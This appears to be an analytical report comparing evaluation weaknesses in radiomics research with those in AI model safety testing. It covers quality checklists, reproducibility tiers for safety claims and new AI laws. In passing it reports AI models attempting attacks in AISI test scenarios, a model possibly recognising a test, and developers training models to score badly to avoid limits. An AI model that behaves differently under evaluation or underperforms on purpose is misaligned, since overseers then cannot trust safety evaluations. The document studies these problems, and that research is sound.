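Exactly one harmful answer is 1.96 times as likely at the unacceptable rate as at the lower one, so it nearly doubles the odds of the unacceptable rate, while the clean result is almost no evidence about which rate is right. In a larger test of about 7,000 attempts, the two results are equally informative, and with about 14,000, a single harmful answer is no longer evidence for either rate. The 3/n bound reflects the same weakness of small clean tests.

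Even a score of zero in a large test can have several explanations. In AISI's scenarios, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 delivered an attack. When GPT-5.5 stopped short, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome. The attack rate was 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5's reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task. That is more reassuring, but Opus 5.5 may also have recognised the test.

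### Which faults threaten which claims

The grades in this table are judgements, based on evidence from both fields, of how much each fault threatens five kinds of claim about an AI model.

| Fault | Has done it once, with a checked result | Succeeds at a stated rate | Is better than another model | Cannot do it | Does no harm in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score depends on prompt, harness or judge | Low | High | Medium | High | High |
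| Too few test items | None | Medium | High if scores are close | Medium | High if harm is rare |
| Only the most favourable result reported | Low | High | High | High | High |
| Leakage of test items | Low if the result is new | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Training towards the test | Low | High | High | Medium | High |
| Confounding with general ability | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Poor elicitation | None | Medium | Medium | High | High |
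| Model recognises the test | None | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Developer replaces the model | None | Medium | Medium | High | High |

A claim about a radiomic signature concerns how often its predictions are right, so it most resembles the claim that an AI model succeeds at a stated rate. AI developers can sometimes make the safer claim that a model has done something once instead, but radiomics has no equivalent.

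For unstable scores and leakage, comparisons between models get a lower threat grade than rates do, because a harsh judge or a leaked benchmark often shifts every model's score in the same direction. Leakage is also little threat to a claim that a model can't do a task, because it usually raises scores. A model that fails even with the answers in its training data probably can't do the task. Training could undermine such a claim, because a developer facing a limit could train a model to score badly.

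Confounding with general ability is most serious for safety claims, since a model may pose little risk mainly because it lacks ability. METR thought this was true of Anthropic's models. Evaluators also have to collect new evidence of harmlessness for a model's successor, whereas a proof checked by Lean remains valid after the model that wrote it is withdrawn.

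## Checklists and standards, and whether they changed practice

Most of the faults in radiomics have known remedies, and since 2017 researchers have collected many of these remedies into scores and checklists. Radiomics papers have improved over that time, but hardly at all on external validation, prospective studies or data sharing. AI evaluation has similar, newer standards, but there is much less evidence on whether people follow them.

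### What the radiomics standards require

Philippe Lambin and colleagues published the Radiomics Quality Score (RQS) in October 2017. It has 16 items, and a study's total can range from −8 to 36 points. These are some of the items:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Prospective study, registered in a trial database | 7 |
| Validation | −5 for none, 2 for patients from the same hospital, up to 5 for several outside datasets |
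| Reducing the number of features, or correcting for multiple tests | 3 if done, −3 if not |
| Open data and code | Up to 4 |
| Calibration | Up to 2 |
| Scanning a phantom on all scanners | 1 |

Suppose a group uses old scans from one hospital. It describes its scan settings (1 point), reduces the number of features (3), reports an AUC with a significance test and resampling (2), compares its signature with the standard method (2) and tests it on held-back patients (2). The study scores 10 points out of 36, or 28%. Without the test on held-back patients, it would lose those 2 points and a further 5, and score 8%.

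CLEAR, a reporting checklist, followed in 2023. It covers what a paper should disclose, so a badly designed study can still meet every item by describing its bad design. *CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)* classes 56 of the 58 items as essential. The list in *Explanation and Elaboration with Examples for CLEAR (CLEAR-E3)* includes the sample size calculation, how the researchers split their data, and how they sorted brightness into bins. With these details, a reader could spot several of the faults that are often hidden in radiomics papers.

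METRICS (2024) is another quality score, with 30 items that an international panel of experts chose and ranked by importance. External testing counts for 7.5% of the total, while data, code and model sharing count for 0.75% each. *METRICS items and conditions* lists one item as a comparison with a non-radiomic approach or proof of added clinical value. A paper would lose points on that item if it never compared its signature with something simpler, such as tumour volume.

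*Radiomics Quality Score 2.0* (2025) updates the RQS to cover fairness, explainability, quality control and harmonisation between scanners. It also sets out nine "readiness levels" that show how close a signature is to clinical use. It is too new for anyone to know its effect.

### Higher scores, with little progress on the hardest items

*Evaluating the impact of the Radiomics Quality Score* (Barry, Kendrick and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,258 scores that reviewers had given to radiomics papers. The mean was 9.4 points, or 26.1% of the maximum, and only 7.2% of the scores reached half the maximum. Some papers appeared more than once because several reviews had scored them. Keles and colleagues counted each of their 1,574 papers once and found a median score of 31%.

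Scores have risen, from an average of 5.6 points for papers published before 2018 to 10.1 for later ones. In Keles and colleagues' data, the median rose almost every year from 2014 to 2023, with a Kendall's tau of 0.908 between year and median. But scores still vary widely among papers from the same year. Barry and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.32 between individual scores and publication year, so the year accounts for about a tenth of the variation (0.32² = 0.10).

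It is hard to say how much of the rise the RQS caused, because there is no comparison group of researchers who had never heard of it. The penalties also make the average very sensitive to basic improvements. Adding a held-back test group is worth 7 points, so the average would rise by 4.5 points if about two-thirds of research groups made only that change.

Scores on ten of the 16 items improved over time, but Barry and colleagues found little or no progress on phantom scans, repeated scans, external validation, prospective studies, cost-effectiveness and open science. They point out that several of these are expensive, and that exploratory studies will not get the points for external validation and prospective design, which make up a third of the maximum score. A low score may therefore be due to a study's early stage rather than to carelessness. But in a field this large, one would expect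 more studies to have got past that stage.

### Authors' ratings of their own papers

Cuocolo (2024), in *CLEAR guideline for radiomics*, found that 2% of the eligible literature had used CLEAR by June 2024, about a year after its publication. Of the 48 original radiomics studies that cited CLEAR, 45 used it for reporting, and 26 of those included a completed checklist.

These papers followed a median of 91% of the checklist, according to their authors. An expert panel then checked each item and found a mean of 66%. A median and a mean are not quite comparable, but the average gap between the two ratings was 21 percentage points. The authors' ratings showed only three items that were followed in fewer than half of the papers, compared with 15 in the experts' ratings, mostly about open science.

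The 2% figure is partly due to timing, since many papers from early 2024 describe work that began before CLEAR existed. The gap in the ratings is more worrying, because the authors had volunteered to fill in a long form that experts could check against the paper, and they still overrated themselves. *Self-reported checklists and quality scoring tools in radiomics* found that only seven of 117 papers included any completed checklist or quality score, and that the self-reported quality scores were again higher than the ones the researchers thought correct.

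Expert ratings also vary. In *MRI radiomics of pancreatic tumours*, five reviewers scored the same paper with CLEAR, and their scores ranged from 45.7% to 82.2%. Barry and colleagues examined 24 reviews in which several people had applied the RQS to the same papers. Agreement, measured by the ICC, was good or excellent in nine reviews, moderate in six and poor in nine.

Agreement between raters can be much better. *Evaluating the quality of radiomics-based studies for endometrial cancer* reports ICCs of 0.90 for the RQS and 0.96 for METRICS, with novices agreeing nearly as well as experts. But reviewers on one team may share an interpretation of unclear items that another team would not. *Explanation and Elaboration with Examples for METRICS (METRICS-E3)* (Kocak, Ammirabile and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the METRICS items had shown low reproducibility. Its 227 worked examples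 are meant to fix this, but nobody has yet tested whether the guide helps.

Shared data and code would let readers check a paper themselves instead of relying on a rating. *Towards reproducible radiomics research* examined 257 papers that leading radiology journals published in 2021 and 2022. Only 16 (6%) shared their data or used public data, 20 (8%) shared their code, and seven did both. Half the papers published the model's formula or feature weights. That is enough for another hospital to try the signature on its own patients, but not to find out whether the original researchers selected features before splitting their data.

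### Does a high score mean a sound result?

Researchers may try to raise a score that journals or funders reward, and the RQS would be easy to raise without improving a study. A group earns 3 points for reducing the number of features even if it does so before cross-validation, which leaks test data into the model. No RQS item concerns the number of patients or requires a negative control, so the 2014 signature would have lost no points for the fault that researchers later found by scrambling the scans. METRICS is better in some of these respects because it includes an item on how researchers divide their data. But a group can also raise its METRICS score by using a checklist such as CLEAR.

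There is little sign so far that researchers are gaming the scores. They have had little reason to, because other people usually score their papers, often years after publication.

The two scores can also differ widely for the same paper. In *Quality appraisal of radiomics-based studies on chondrosarcoma using METhodological RadiomICs Score (METRICS)*, one reader gave a single paper 94.8% on METRICS and 38.9% on the RQS. Much of the difference comes from which items each score includes. A registered prospective study is worth 19% of the maximum RQS, but the METRICS panel could not agree on an item about prospective data collection and left it out. Pozzi and colleagues report average METRICS scores of 52% for prostate MRI, 54.5% for heart scans and 57% for glioma. Because the items differ, these averages don't show that those fields are twice as good as the RQS suggests.

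A useful quality score should predict which results will hold up. The best evidence on this comes from attempts to predict MGMT methylation from MRI scans. *Quality assessment of the MRI-radiomics studies for MGMT promoter methylation prediction* reports a pooled AUC of 0.778 across 15 studies. Total quality and reporting scores did not significantly predict a study's AUC. But the studies that had external validation and included only the most aggressive tumours had a pooled AUC of 0.647, which is closer to the 0.56 to 0.62 or so found in large re-tests. Knowing whether a study had tested outside patients was therefore more useful than knowing its total score. With only 15 studies, though, the analysis could easily have missed a real link between total score and AUC.

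Other reviews compare one quality measure with another. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of CT and MRI radiomics*, which covers ovarian cancer, papers with a low risk of bias on a separate assessment also had higher RQS totals. This suggests that the RQS measures something real about a study's methods. None of these reviews compared each paper's score with how its signature later performed in independent patients, which would be a more direct test. According to a post on the European Society of Radiology's journal site, it is still uncertain whether CLEAR and METRICS improve studies or bring signatures closer to clinical use.

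### Standards for AI evaluation

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and other leading conferences later adopted it. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, counted the NeurIPS papers that mention GitHub, a website where programmers publish software, as a rough measure of code sharing. The number rose between 2019 and 2024, most noticeably after the conference opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. Many papers still did not mention GitHub, and a paper may mention it only to credit someone else's software.

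AI researchers seem to share more code and data than radiomics researchers. More than half of the software engineering papers that Angermeir and colleagues tried to check came with at least some code or data, but they could run very few of the studies.

Newer standards specifically cover AI evaluations. In 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for how developers should describe tests in the reports they publish with new models, starting with tests for chemical and biological risks. Other proposals would have evaluators disclose the harness used in agent tests, or fill in a structured factsheet for each benchmark. Nobody seems to have counted how many model reports follow any of these, so it is not yet clear whether adoption is higher than in radiomics, where 2% of papers used CLEAR.

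*Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine-readable record of an evaluation. For the multiple-choice test MMLU, one file defines the questions, the form of a valid answer (a single letter from A to D) and the measure (accuracy). Anyone who tests a model publishes a second file that links to the first and adds the model, its answers and its scores in each subject area. Software can then check that the second file supplies everything the first requires.

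Benjelloun and colleagues also want AI agents to use these records to rebuild evaluations without the original code. They tried this on five benchmark papers from NeurIPS 2025. Agents first wrote the records from the papers, then wrote working evaluations from the records. They report accurate reproductions but describe the work as a feasibility test, and five papers are too few to show how often the method would work.

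A record of this kind would prevent some of the problems Angermeir and colleagues ran into, such as papers that did not name the model. Its completeness is also harder to overstate than that of a self-completed checklist, because a program can detect empty fields. But a program can't check whether an entry is true, or whether the evaluator ran the test ten times and recorded only the best result.

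### Safety claims that outsiders cannot check

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for stricter rules. It argues that in most of machine learning, researchers have to disclose more when a claim matters more, but that in AI safety the reverse is often true, which it calls an "evidential inversion". For example, anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition test because the code and test images are public. But when outside experts find that a model gives no dangerous help with biological weapons, the report may be a few paragraphs that omit the test, the threshold and the reason for choosing it.

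Vishwarupe and colleagues ranked claims from most to least reproducible by judgement, not by counting successful reruns. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. They chose it because they consider its disclosure the most cooperative that anyone can currently observe. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside organisations published evaluations. But Anthropic had redacted key sections of the risk assessment, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims.

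In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere graded AI developers on what they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100, and no major developer adequately reported train–test overlap, the direct measure of contamination.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors who submit a paper to NeurIPS list every safety claim in it about a highly capable model. The rule would cover claims that a model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or fit for release, but not a plain benchmark score. For each claim, the authors would state which version of the model they tested, in what setting and with which safeguards switched on. They would also assign the claim to one of three tiers:

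| Tier | When it applies | What the authors share | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Publishing the test adds no serious risk | Prompts, code, marking rules, data or substitutes, and the model version | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| 2. Controlled | Publishing would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Full materials for a confidential panel or approved auditors, and a public summary | A strong conclusion with qualifications |
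| 3. Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, not a decision to release |

An invented paper on training a model to refuse requests about weapons illustrates the tiers. Its claim that refusals rose from 71% to 94% on a public benchmark belongs in tier 1. Its claim that the model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts belongs in tier 2. Its observation that 90 days of monitoring showed no growing problem belongs in tier 3, so it can't justify a release.

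Publishing a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks could itself help an attacker. Tier 2 exists for this reason, and it has precedents in medical ethics boards, classified peer review and the private reporting of software flaws. The proposal has a drawback when nobody outside the company may see a test. Under tier 3, the developer could not use that test to support a release, even if it gave excellent evidence that the model is safe. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this drawback because a reader cannot tell excellent evidence from poor evidence when both are secret.

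Confidential reviewers could also leak material or be too close to the companies. The proposed panel would have five to seven members, all unaffiliated academics or staff of government AI safety institutes. They would serve fixed terms, and nobody could review a company they had worked with in the past five years. The pilot would take at most five papers per conference, which shows how few such reviewers there are.

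Vishwarupe and colleagues also consider the objection that developers might publish elsewhere. They reply that companies want the credibility of peer review and that regulators give peer-reviewed work more weight. This seems the weakest of their answers, because companies already justify releases in their own reports, which a conference has no power over. To the objection that models behave differently in real use, they reply that details of the test setting would not remove that uncertainty but would let readers see where it comes from.

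Under Tier 1, developers may later train on published prompts. Sharing substitutes, such as similar items by the same writers, would reduce this risk while keeping the real test private. In its first year, the plan also depends heavily on authors' own answers. Ordinary reviewers would check that the list of claims is present and coherent, and pass a claim to specialists only when judging its validity requires their expertise. Radiomics authors overrated themselves by 21 points under a similar arrangement.

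### Legal duties

Laws can bind companies that conference rules don't reach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they test for and limit serious risks, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require frameworks from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes a law that goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the models with the greatest potential for harm to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods.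 Publishing a framework does not by itself let outsiders repeat a test. An independent auditor could come closer to doing so, depending on how much of the evidence the company has to show.
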